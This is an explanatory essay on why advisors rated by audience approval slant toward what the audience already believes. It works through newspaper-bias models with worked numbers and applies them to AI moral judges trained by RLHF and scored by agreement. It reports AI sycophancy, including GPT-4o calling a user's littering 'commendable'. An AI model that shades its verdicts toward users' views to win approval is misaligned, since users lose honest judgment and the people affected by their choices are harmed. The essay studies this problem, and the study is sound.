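# Why advisors judged by agreement tell audiences what they already believe, and what this means for AI moral judges

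## Advisors, audiences and AI systems that give moral verdicts

An advisor is anyone or anything that reports judgments to other people and whose standing depends on those reports, such as a newspaper, a stock analyst, a doctor or an AI chatbot. Since the early 1990s, economists have modeled how advisors behave when their standing depends on what their audience thinks of their reports. A recurring result is that an advisor who wants to seem accurate will shade its reports toward what the audience already believes, even if the audience only wants the truth. AI systems now give moral verdicts on everything from broken promises to family quarrels, and developers train and test many of these systems by how well their answers match what people approve of. This raises the question of whether the economists' result also applies to these systems.

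*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of chat. For example, a participant might describe falling out with a flatmate over an unpaid bill and ask who was at fault. At the end, she rates the quality of the answer and says how likely she is to use the system again. The flatmate, who might tell the story differently, is not part of the chat. No court will hear the case, and no later event will settle who was at fault in the way that next week's weather settles a forecast. Her rating is therefore the only score the answer gets.

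In that exchange, the AI is the advisor and the woman is its audience, meaning the people who receive the reports and judge how good the advisor is. Her prior is the probability she gives to a claim before hearing the advisor. Say she is 80% sure that the flatmate was to blame. The advisor's signal is its private evidence about the question. For a newspaper, the signal might be what a reporter saw. For the AI, it is whatever its reading of her story supports, though that evidence may not be entirely private, since she wrote the story. The advisor's reputation is how likely the audience thinks it is that the advisor is of high quality. Slant means reporting the audience's favoured answer when the advisor's own signal points the other way. Verification means that the audience learns the right answer after the report, from a source other than the advisor.

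An advisor can give a wrong verdict without slanting it. The Decoder, in its coverage of the same research, described a person who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply on Reddit, a discussion site, explained that without bins, visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was a pity that the park had no bins. That may be slant, or the model may have weighed the case badly. Readers cannot tell which from the reply alone, because slant depends on what the advisor's signal was. AI researchers usually speak of sycophancy, which is an AI system's tendency to endorse the user's stated or implied view beyond what the evidence supports. Sycophancy is easier to measure from outside than slant because it depends on the evidence and not on anything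 private to the advisor.

### Bayes' rule, for a forecast and for a forecaster

Reputation changes as reports come in, and the models assume that audiences change it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A weather forecaster makes a convenient example. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in her town, so her prior for rain tomorrow is 0.3. She then sees that the barometer is falling, which happens before 80% of wet days and before 20% of dry ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, and divides by the chance of seeing it at all:

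P(rain | falling) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Her signal has raised her estimate from 30% to 63%. It is still below 80% because dry days were more common and some of them have falling pressure too.

Her listeners can apply the same rule to her. Say they know that forecasters come in two kinds, good ones who are right on 90% of days and mediocre ones who are right on 60%, and they think she is equally likely to be either. Her reputation is then 0.5. She announces rain, and it rains:

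P(good | right) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

If the day stays dry, the calculation becomes 0.05 / 0.25 and her reputation drops to 0.2. A miss lowers her reputation more than a hit raises it, because good forecasters seldom miss.

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) gives the general form of this calculation as p(t | m, x) = p(t) f(m | x, t) / f(m | x). Here t is the expert's ability, m is her message and x is the true state of the world, so p(t | m, x) is the audience's belief about her ability once it knows both what she reported and what happened. The listeners learn x when they get wet or stay dry. In the quarrel over the bill, the woman never learns x. She can still judge the AI, but she has to use her own belief about who was at fault in place of x, so her opinion on the question becomes part of her opinion of the advisor.

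### How approval training works

Chatbots like the one she is using have usually gone through approval training, which rewards a model for answers that raters prefer. A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, who scores the answers. The main form of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

The developer first has the model produce two or more answers to the same prompt and asks raters which they like better. Next the developer fits a reward model to those choices, that is, a second model that predicts how much raters would like a given answer. The usual assumption is that each answer has a score r and that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability

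P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Finally, the developer adjusts the AI so that its answers earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is there because answers very different from those the raters saw can earn scores that no rater would endorse.

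The formula has no term for truth, so truth can affect the reward model only through the raters' preferences. When a rater checks a sum or looks up a date, the preference partly reflects whether the answer is correct, and the reward model can learn from that. A rater judging a moral question about an unpaid bill has nothing to look up, so the preference can't reflect that kind of check.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) spread because it worked. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) credit Christiano and colleagues with showing that pairwise human comparisons can replace rewards engineers specify by hand, and Ouyang and colleagues with finding that RLHF can make people prefer a smaller model to a much larger one trained without it.

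### Where approval enters an AI moral judge

An AI moral judge is an AI system that gives verdicts on whether conduct is right or wrong. Human approval influences such a system through the labels in its training data, benchmarks that score how closely it matches human verdicts, and users' choices about which system to return to. Each involves a different audience, and these audiences may want different verdicts.

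Delphi is the best-known early example of training on human labels. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained an existing language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on everyday situations. When a user typed in a phrase, Delphi returned a verdict, such as that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. The public demo received more than four million queries. The developers trained Delphi to predict people's judgments directly, without RLHF, so people's approval was a label for the model to reproduce.

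Much of that approval came from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of the project, traced the sources of the Norm Bank and found that the forum made up all or a substantial part of three of the underlying datasets. The situation is nearly the same as that of the woman and her flatmate, except that bystanders give the score. They have prior beliefs too, but less reason than she does to want a verdict in her favour.

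Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on Norm Bank judgments it had not seen in training. It gave the crowd's answer 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, then the best-known language model. Delphi had learned to predict a certain population's verdicts, which was the stated aim, but its score is little evidence of the principles behind them. Utilitarians judge acts by their total consequences, while deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) pointed out that both would call killing four people worse than killing one, so agreement on that item cannot distinguish the two views.

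Researchers still score moral verdicts by agreement. In August 2026 Machidon and colleagues took 500 short scenarios from an older benchmark named ETHICS, had three people label each one, and used the majority label as the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched it on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. The annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time, though this figure compares individuals with each other, not with a majority. Machidon and colleagues call the majority label a pragmatic comparison point and expressly not moral ground truth. Their scoring still treats it as the right answer and gives a two-to-one verdict the same weight as a unanimous one.

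The researchers also collected reasons. For the everyday-morality items, annotators ticked the principles that made an act wrong, such as harm or dishonesty. The researchers measured overlap between two judges as the number of principles both ticked divided by the number either ticked. The overlap was 0.35 between people and models and only 0.42 between one person and another, so much of the mismatch reflects disagreement among people.

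Whether a verdict matches consensus can also affect how readers judge the rest of an answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice faults in the reasoning an AI model gives for its moral verdicts. It counted a verdict as correct when it matched a label from annotator consensus, again with the caveat that consensus is not moral truth. When the verdict went against the label, participants generally trusted the model less and reported more errors, even in reasoning that had none. The paper cautiously suggests that some participants took a verdict they disagreed with as evidence of faulty reasoning. If so, they were judging the advisor's quality by how far its verdict was from their own belief.

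MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark of moral dilemmas, uses experts instead of a crowd. Professional philosophers write 10 to 30 criteria for each case, and an automated judge decides whether a model's answer meets each one. Models do worse on this than on matching labels. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, dispute that this shows poor moral reasoning. On a sample of 100 cases, open-ended answers from three leading models scored between 68 and 72 out of 100. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write the criteria themselves, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria. They also found that 44% of the human-written rubrics broke the benchmark's rule on generality, and that rewriting them raised model scores by 18.4 points on average.

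The case that the original scores were too pessimistic is good. But the coverage figure is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because a small model with 8 billion parameters reached 86% and beat one of the leading three. A measure that barely separates small models from leading ones may be rewarding long lists of plausible considerations. Either way, an expert rubric changes whose approval counts and divides that approval among many small questions instead of one verdict, but it does not supply the missing answer key.

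The last route is the user's own choice. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated affirming answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality than answers that disagreed with them, and put their likelihood of returning 13% higher. Participants stated that intention after a single encounter and did not have to choose between real products. Cheng and colleagues infer from these preferences that models have probably already been pushed toward appeasement, since developers optimise for immediate user satisfaction, but their experiments did not test the effect on training.

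### Where the economic idea came from

The idea began with research on firms. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective evaluation. Two 2006 papers studied the same problem in advice to the public. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's "Media Bias and Reputation" dealt with news media. According to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a plain-language account of the paper, bias can arise even when consumers care only about the truth and media firms care only about profit. Ottaviani and Sørensen dealt with experts such as stock analysts. They used the name "reputational cheap talk" for advice that costs nothing to give and comes from an expert who cares only about seeming well informed.

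Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast their model with Crawford and Sobel's from 1982, in which advice goes wrong because the advisor and the listener want different things. Their own expert has no stake in the listener's decision, but in their main examples she still leans toward the expected answer, because an extreme prediction looks like the product of a poor signal. She does this even though her audience later learns the truth, which suggests that verification may not fully solve the problem.

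The economic models in this literature can explain the woman's rating without assuming that she enjoys hearing she was right. If she is fairly sure that the flatmate was to blame, an advisor that blames the woman instead will seem inaccurate to her, and she can mark it down while honestly trying to reward accuracy. Telling raters to ignore their feelings would help if they were rewarding advisors for pleasing them, but it would do nothing about low ratings that come from sincere judgments of accuracy. This raises the questions of what these models predict for AI moral judges whose training and scores depend on human approval, and which ways of evaluating such systems remove the incentive to slant their verdicts.

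## Why an advisor who wants to seem accurate leans toward what the audience believes

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, the 2005 working paper behind their 2006 article, Gentzkow and Shapiro start with one newspaper whose readers all hold the same beliefs. The newspaper slants its reports even though neither it nor its readers want slant for its own sake.

### One newspaper and its readers

Suppose a town newspaper is investigating whether the mayor sold a building contract to a friend. R is the answer that readers think more likely, and L is the other. Readers are 70% sure that the mayor is innocent, so R is innocence and their prior θ (theta) is 0.7.

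The newspaper may be one of two types. A high-quality newspaper always finds out the truth and prints it. A normal newspaper gets a signal that is correct with probability π (pi), and it can print either answer. Say π is 0.8. If the mayor is guilty, a normal newspaper's reporters find evidence of guilt 80% of the time and misleading evidence of innocence 20% of the time. The newspaper knows its own type, but readers do not. Readers initially believe it is high-quality with probability λ (lambda), which is its reputation. Say λ is 0.5.

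Each reader uses the story to choose between two actions, such as voting for or against the mayor, and gets a payoff of 1 if the action fits the truth and 0 otherwise. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that θ lies between one half and π, so even a normal newspaper's evidence is strong enough to change a reader's mind.

Readers buy the newspaper before they know what is in it, so today's story can affect only future profit. That profit rises with the newspaper's reputation, because people will pay more for a source they think is better informed. The newspaper therefore prints whichever answer will leave its reputation higher. Gentzkow and Shapiro also study readers who may later learn the truth or can compare rival newspapers, and slant tends to be lower in both cases. The mechanism is easiest to see when there is only one newspaper and readers never find out whether the mayor took the money.

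### Why agreement is evidence of quality

Suppose for now that both types print what they find, and that readers know this. A high-quality newspaper will clear the mayor whenever he is innocent, which readers expect 70% of the time. A normal newspaper will clear him if he is innocent and its evidence is right, or if he is guilty and its evidence is wrong:

P(clears him | normal) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

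Bayes' rule then gives the newspaper's reputation after each story:

P(high-quality | clears him) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.62) ≈ 0.53

P(high-quality | accuses him) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.38) ≈ 0.44

The difference comes from the mistakes readers expect a normal newspaper to make. In 100 such investigations, they expect 70 mayors to be innocent and 30 to be guilty. A normal newspaper would wrongly accuse 14 of the innocent mayors and wrongly clear 6 of the guilty ones. Because more of its mistakes are accusations, an accusation makes readers suspect that the newspaper is a normal one.

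Readers who reason this way still take the newspaper's story into account. When it accuses the mayor, the probability they give to his guilt rises from 30% to 79%, but they also think slightly less of the newspaper. Both changes follow from applying the same rule to the story.

Gentzkow and Shapiro state the general result as Lemma 1. Reputation after a story that supports R depends on how much more often a high-quality newspaper would print it than a normal one. Write a for the chance that a normal newspaper prints R when R is true, and b for the chance that it prints R when L is true. Then

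P(prints R | high-quality) / P(prints R | normal) = θ / (θa + (1 − θ)b) = 1 / (a + b(1 − θ)/θ)

As θ rises, (1 − θ)/θ falls, so the whole ratio rises if normal newspapers sometimes print R by mistake (b > 0). The surer readers are of R, the more a story supporting R improves the newspaper's reputation and the more a story supporting L harms it. The lemma also shows that printing R improves the newspaper's reputation less when readers expect normal newspapers to print R more often, because a and b are then larger.

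### How far the newspaper goes

If readers expect honest reporting, a normal newspaper that has found evidence against the mayor will still clear him, because accusing him leaves its reputation at 0.44 and clearing him raises it to 0.53. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, a situation in which the newspaper does the best it can given what readers expect, and readers' expectations are correct.

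Clearing the mayor every time is not an equilibrium either. If normal newspapers never accused him, an accusation could only come from a high-quality newspaper, so printing one would raise a newspaper's reputation to 1, while clearing him would lower it to 0.41. Normal newspapers would therefore start printing accusations.

The equilibrium lies between these extremes. A normal newspaper with evidence against the mayor clears him some fraction of the time, which I will call σ (sigma). If readers expect σ to be 10%, the newspaper's reputation is 0.52 if it clears him and 0.47 if it accuses him, so it still gains by agreeing with them. If they expect 40%, the figures are 0.48 and 0.57, so it gains by disagreeing. The two reports earn the same reputation only when a normal newspaper clears the mayor as often as a high-quality one would, which is with probability θ.

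That condition gives the size of the slant. An honest normal newspaper prints R with probability θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π), which falls short of θ by (2θ − 1)(1 − π). To make up the shortfall it has to misreport some of its contrary signals, which it receives with probability θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π. Dividing the shortfall by that probability gives

σ = (2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

With θ = 0.7 and π = 0.8, a normal newspaper that finds evidence against the mayor clears him about one time in five (0.08 / 0.38 ≈ 0.21).

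At this point the newspaper's reputation is 0.5 after either story, the same as when it began. Readers have already allowed for the slant, so the newspaper gains nothing from it. It can't persuade them to expect honesty either, because if they did, it could again improve its reputation by agreeing with them.

The model has other equilibria. When no one will check the story, a newspaper's payoff from each story is the same whether its evidence points to innocence or guilt, so the payoffs give it no reason to follow the evidence. In one extreme case, normal newspapers ignore their evidence and clear the mayor at random 70% of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro mention this case but concentrate on the equilibrium that gives readers the most information, which they show is the one that survives if there is even a small chance of verification. The 21% figure is therefore the least slant the model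 allows without verification, and the true amount could be greater.

The table shows how the slant changes with the strength of the readers' prior when π is 0.8. The last column gives a normal newspaper's overall accuracy if readers are right as often as their prior implies, for example 70% of the time when they are 70% sure.

| Readers' prior θ | Contrary evidence reported as confirming | Error rate when readers are right | Error rate when readers are wrong | Overall accuracy |
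|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 0.60 | 9% | 18% | 27% | 78.2% |
| 0.70 | 21% | 16% | 37% | 77.9% |
| 0.75 | 29% | 14% | 43% | 78.6% |
| 0.79 | 36% | 13% | 48% | 79.6% |

Slant rises with θ and falls as the newspaper's evidence gets better. With θ held at 0.7, slant is 25% when π is 0.75, 12% when π is 0.9 and about 1% when π is 0.99. A very accurate newspaper already prints R almost as often as R is true, so it has little to gain by imitating a better one. Since θ must be below π, slant always stays below 1 − 1/(2π), which is less than one half.

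The formula does not contain λ, the newspaper's initial reputation, because the two stories lead to the same reputation only if both types of newspaper are equally likely to print each one. A newspaper with a 1% chance of being high-quality therefore slants as much as one with a 50% chance. This holds only if the newspaper cares about nothing except its reputation. If readers expected honesty from the 1% newspaper, clearing the mayor would leave its reputation at 1.1% and accusing him would leave it at 0.8%. A reporter's slight guilt about burying a true story could outweigh so small a gain, so in practice we should expect less slant where readers think almost no source is any good.

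### Who pays for the slant

Slant sometimes corrects the newspaper's mistakes. If the mayor is innocent, any evidence against him is misleading, so ignoring some of it lowers the newspaper's error rate from 20% to 16%. If he is guilty, the evidence against him is sound, so ignoring some of it raises the error rate from 20% to 37%.

Slant lowers the newspaper's overall accuracy only from 80% to 77.9%. Someone who checked its average record would see little wrong, because the extra mistakes fall in the minority of cases where the readers' own belief was mistaken, which are also the only cases where the newspaper could have helped them. Readers who ignored the newspaper and acted on their prior would be right 70% of the time. An honest normal newspaper adds 10 percentage points to that and a slanted one adds 7.9, so slant removes 21% of the newspaper's value to them. For any θ and π in the model,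 the share of a normal newspaper's value that slant removes equals σ.

Readers can't fully correct for this slant, even if they know how often it happens. They know that a normal newspaper misreports 21% of its contrary evidence, but not which stories are affected. When a normal newspaper accuses the mayor, the accusation is right 63% of the time with or without slant. When it clears him, the story is right 84% of the time, against 90% under honest reporting, and readers can't tell from the story whether it is one of the wrong ones. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a survey of the theory, contrasts this with a source that always adds the same amount to a number. Readers who know the amount can subtract it and recover the original number.

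Slanting its reports may hurt the newspaper as well. By Proposition 2 in Gentzkow and Shapiro, when a newspaper is very unlikely to be high-quality, requiring it to report its signal truthfully would leave readers at least as well off and the newspaper strictly better off. In the example, a newspaper with λ close to zero that charges readers what its story is worth to them collects about a fifth less because of the slant. It gains almost nothing in return, because its reputation stays close to zero whatever it prints.

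The proposition does not cover newspapers with a good reputation. Honest reporting would help readers tell the types apart, which is good for a high-quality newspaper and bad for a normal one. The damage to the normal newspaper would be small here. With λ at 0.5, and if it shares the readers' prior, its expected reputation under honest reporting would be 0.496 instead of 0.5. The result also rests on the pricing assumption that making the newspaper more useful to readers always raises its profits and never leaves readers worse off.

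Even if both sides would gain from honesty, the newspaper cannot credibly promise it, because readers cannot see its evidence and so cannot tell whether it has kept the promise. Gentzkow and colleagues, who review several reasons why audiences might choose sources that agree with them, identify this inability to commit as the crucial condition for distorted reports. They find that an audience that wants information will usually not receive such reports unless advisors care about reputation and cannot commit to telling the truth.

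The welfare calculation covers only the newspaper and its readers. It leaves out a builder in another town who lost the contract because of the bribe. When readers wrongly believe the mayor is innocent, slant makes it more likely that the newspaper will leave the builder without a remedy, and neither her loss nor her opinion affects what it prints.

### If high-quality advisors can also pander

The model assumes that high-quality newspapers are honest, which matters a great deal because normal newspapers slant their reports to resemble them. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Supplemental Appendix* (2005), high-quality newspapers can also print whatever earns them the most. The original equilibrium survives only because readers may later check what was printed. A high-quality newspaper knows the truth, so it has more to gain from that possibility than a normal one does.

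Without verification, that advantage disappears. Both stories lead to the same reputation, so a high-quality newspaper has no more reason to be honest than a normal one. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe an equilibrium in which every newspaper prints R whatever it knows, because readers would assume that anyone who printed L was normal. They set it aside as uninteresting, since such reports are worthless to readers. That is reasonable for a theory of news markets, where people do pay for newspapers. It is less reassuring where nobody ever checks, because the model then gives good advisors no reason to stay honest. The assumption that they do has to stand for something outside the model, such as professional integrity.

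High-quality newspapers in the model are also never wrong, but the argument doesn't require that. Suppose good weather forecasters are right 90% of the time and mediocre ones 60%, as in the earlier example, and listeners are 70% sure of rain and will never learn what the weather was. A forecaster who starts with a reputation of 0.5 would have 0.55 after predicting rain and 0.425 after predicting a dry day. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that agreeing with the audience helps a source's reputation in this way for any set of possible reports, provided that each report is stronger evidence when it comes from a high-quality source than from a low-quality one.

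That condition can fail if poor advisors are known flatterers who contradict their audience only when they are certain. A contradiction from one of them would then be better evidence than one from a good advisor who sometimes makes honest mistakes, so it would no longer count against the advisor in the same way. Audiences that suspect flattery may therefore reward disagreement. Whether advisors gain by agreeing or disagreeing depends on both the kind and the number of mistakes people expect from bad advisors.

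### If the evidence comes in degrees

The model has two possible answers, two signals and two stories, so a newspaper slants by printing the opposite of what it found. Real newspapers rarely do this. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare three accounts of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra, all based on the same facts. Fox News reported that American forces had killed "at least 54" Iraqis, the New York Times wrote "as many as 54" and added that Iraqis disputed the figure, and Al Jazeera reported that the only corpses at the city's hospital were those of civilians. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that a newspaper's choice of facts and wording still lets readers infer what it believes happened, so the simple model is a fair approximation.

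In the appendix, the newspaper's evidence also varies in strength, though it still prints one of two stories. The newspaper then prints R unless the evidence against R passes a threshold, which is higher when readers are surer of R. It therefore buries only weak contrary evidence, which sounds more like what an ordinary editor does than picking 21% of contrary findings at random.

This version also changes how often the newspaper errs when its readers are wrong and when they are right. Suppose that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve centred on a point favouring innocence if the mayor is innocent, and on an equally distant point favouring guilt if he is guilty. Suppose also that a newspaper that printed whichever answer the evidence favoured would be right 80% of the time. With θ at 0.7 and almost no chance of verification, concern for its reputation leads the newspaper to bury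 evidence of guilt that is less than about 0.3 standard deviations past the midpoint. Its error rate is then 29% when readers are wrong, compared with 37% in the two-signal model, and 13% when they are right.

If the readers' prior is well founded, leaning toward it raises the source's overall accuracy from 80% to 82%, because weak evidence should not overturn a well-founded belief. Someone who was rightly 70% sure of the mayor's innocence should still think him innocent after seeing one slightly suspicious document. This never comes up in the two-signal version, where every signal is strong enough to settle the matter. Gentzkow and colleagues make a related point about sources that must compress a lot of evidence into a short verdict. A rational reader prefers a source that leans her way, because it draws the line between verdicts roughly where she would.

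So leaning toward the audience is harmful only to the extent that the audience's prior is poor. If the mayor is actually as likely to be guilty as innocent, the same behaviour lowers the newspaper's accuracy from 80% to 79%. The average loss is small, but errors on one side again rise much more. Proposition 2 applies to the two-signal model, and it does not show that every lean toward common opinion makes people worse off.

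### Whether people judge sources this way

The model works only if audiences rate a source more highly when it agrees with them. The best-known evidence for this is a death penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They gave 48 undergraduates, half of them supporters of capital punishment and half opponents, two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. Each student read a summary of the results, then a description of the method with some criticisms, and rated both studies on a scale from −8 to 8.

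Supporters rated how well the researchers had done each study, giving an average of 1.5 to the one that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that found none. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which finding, so a better method cannot explain the gap. They concluded that people with strong opinions examine evidence in a biased way, accepting what supports their view and criticizing the rest.

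Gentzkow and Shapiro reply that the ratings are equally consistent with Bayes' rule. A student who has good reason to think that the death penalty deters murder should suspect a study that finds otherwise, just as readers who trust the mayor should suspect the newspaper that accuses him. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 1993 study by Koehler in which scientists also rated experiments more highly when the results agreed with their own views. We cannot tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right, because both predict a gap in the same direction. We would need to know how big a gap Bayes' rule justifies, which the experiment did not measure.

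Lord and colleagues reported that, after reading both studies, students who supported capital punishment said they had become more favourable to it, and students who opposed it said they had become less so. This is a problem for the Bayesian account, in which readers lower their opinion of the newspaper that accuses the mayor but still move toward believing the accusation.

Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people online and got very similar ratings. Supporters rated the study that agreed with them 3.24 points higher for quality, and opponents rated theirs 2.81 points higher. They also reproduced the reported widening of the gap between the two groups' views. But they argue that the original design could not show what caused it, because every student saw the same mixture of evidence and there was no control group. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts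 of evidence for and against deterrence, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they saw.

Other researchers have found the same combination. Across four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that real polarization after mixed evidence happens but is infrequent. People seem to rate a source lower when it contradicts them but still learn from it, as the model assumes. These findings don't show that they lower their rating by the right amount.

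Surveys of trust in the news also fit the model, but they are weaker evidence. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite one in which nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with fewer than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, an American public broadcaster, the figures were more than 35% of liberals and fewer than 20% of conservatives. Other surveys found partisan gaps in other years and for more outlets. Pew Research Center (2004) found that about half as many Republicans as Democrats rated a range of major outlets as credible, including the New York Times and the three big television networks. In Pew Research Center (2012), a majority of Democrats gave good believability ratings to every outlet in the survey except Fox.

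People with different politics may watch different programmes on the same channel, and someone may distrust an outlet because it really is slanted against her side. Gentzkow and Shapiro try to address part of this with a 2002 Gallup poll of about 10,000 people in nine mostly Muslim countries. They wanted to know whether people who thought worse of the United States before watching CNN would rate it as a worse news source. The poll did not record earlier opinions, so they used how important religion was to each person, which was unlikely to depend on watching television news and went with a less favourable view of the United States. More religious respondents rated CNN only slightly lower. An increase of one standard deviation in religious importance went with a fall of about 5% of a standard deviation in CNN's rating. Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge that they could not control for what respondents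 had seen.

There is also evidence that newspapers print what their readers believe, but it does not always show that they do so to seem accurate. Writing in 1938 about lynching in the American South, Ames described newspaper editors who all privately opposed mob violence, but whose editorials reflected the views of the people whose goodwill kept their papers in business. Since we know what these editors thought, this is a clear case of slant on a moral question. But a reader who cancels her subscription because an editorial offends her is not judging its accuracy, so the editors might have written the same things even if their readers had thought them perfectly well informed.

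Even if people judge sources roughly as Bayes' rule requires, the model also assumes that they know how much the newspaper slants. The slant stops at 21% only when readers expect it and discount agreement accordingly. If readers instead always believed the newspaper was honest, its reputation would be 0.53 whenever it cleared the mayor and 0.44 whenever it accused him, however often it did either. A normal newspaper would then clear every mayor, so it would be wrong whenever its readers were.

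Gentzkow and colleagues describe a 2011 model by Stone in which reporters and readers both process information with a bias, but readers believe they are unbiased. Readers therefore conclude that reporters who share their politics must be unbiased too, and they seek out distorted news while trying to avoid it. These readers still want the truth, but they lack the suspicion of reporters who agree with them that limits slant in the original model.

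## Other ways the wish to seem well informed distorts advice

Readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model want the truth but get slanted news because they cannot tell how good their newspaper is. A newspaper might clear the mayor to seem accurate to such readers, but it might also do so because its readers enjoy good news about him, or because its owner hopes for a building contract. The story would be the same in all three cases. However, the chance that the mayor's bank records would come out a month later would give only the newspaper that wants to seem accurate a reason not to print it. Removing a distortion therefore requires knowing its cause, and economists have modeled quite a few causes.

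### Readers who enjoy being told they are right

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2004), in *The Market for News*, a draft of an article they published in 2005, assume that readers dislike news that contradicts them. A newspaper receives some data d, such as a figure for economic growth, and reports n = d + s, where s is the slant it adds. Readers hold a belief b. A reader who buys the newspaper at price P gets

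U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is the value of reading the news at all. The term with χ (chi) is her dislike of slant in itself, since it takes effort to see through. The term with φ (phi) is her dislike of news that is far from what she believes. A newspaper with no rivals does best by giving her the mixture she likes most and charging for it, so it reports

n = [φ / (χ + φ)] b + [χ / (χ + φ)] d

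If the reader dislikes both equally, the report falls halfway between her belief and the data. If she expects growth of 3% and the data show 1%, she will come away thinking it is 2%.

The newspaper can create that impression without printing anything false. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two stories about a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One has the headline "Recession fears grow", gives only the new rate, quotes a gloomy economist and shows a queue for benefits. The other has the headline "Turnaround in sight", gives only the 0.2-point rise and quotes a cheerful stock strategist.

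If φ is zero, the slant disappears, even when there is only one newspaper. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that readers who want only accuracy will get it. Gentzkow and Shapiro reach the opposite conclusion because readers in their model are unsure how good the newspaper is. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers know how a newspaper slants before they buy it, and every newspaper has the same data, so readers learn nothing about a newspaper's quality from its stories.

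The two theories also differ on competition. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a rival tends to reduce slant because it helps readers find out who was wrong. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's, a second newspaper in a town where everyone agrees lowers the price but doesn't change the slant. If readers disagree, competition increases the slant, because the two newspapers move apart to avoid a price war. Each slants toward a point one and a half times as far from the centre as its most extreme reader. Someone who reads both is well informed, since each newspaper prints the facts that the other leaves out, but the average reader gets more biased news than she would from a monopolist.

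This suggests studying how slant changes when a new outlet opens, but outlets open for many reasons, including changes in what readers believe. A cleaner test would remove the uncertainty about quality by telling people that two sources are each right 80% of the time, whatever the truth turns out to be, and then letting them choose. People who used agreement only as a clue to quality would no longer need it, but people who enjoy agreement would still pick the source that agrees with them.

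In a 2024 experiment, Thaler asked people for the number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. He then showed them a message placing the answer above or below that number, and asked how likely it was that the message came from a truthful source. Each person considered both messages equally likely to be true, so Bayes' rule gave no reason to trust one more than the other. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) reports that people still judged politically congenial news more likely to be truthful. Their preferences had affected their estimate of the source's quality, so asking people to rate only accuracy would not fully separate taste from inference. Mullainathan and Shleifer also cite Lord and colleagues' death penalty experiment in support of a taste for confirmation, though inferences about quality could also explain its ratings.

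### Advisors with a stake in the decision

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the advisor's interests differ from the listener's. For example, the advisor could be a roofer who knows how much of a homeowner's roof is damaged and tells her how much to replace. She wants to replace exactly the damaged part, which is equally likely to be any share of the roof from 0% to 100%. He always wants her to replace 10 percentage points more than the damaged part.

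The roofer can't credibly give her an exact figure. If she believed it, he would add ten points, and if she subtracted ten, he would add twenty. But he can credibly tell her whether the damage is above or below 30%. She then replaces the middle of the range he names, which is 15% if he says below and 65% if he says above. A roofer who finds exactly 30% damage would like her to replace 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%, so he doesn't mind which he says. He prefers the smaller job if there is less damage than that and the larger one if there is more, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted her to replace at least 25 points too much, she would learn nothing even from this rough message.

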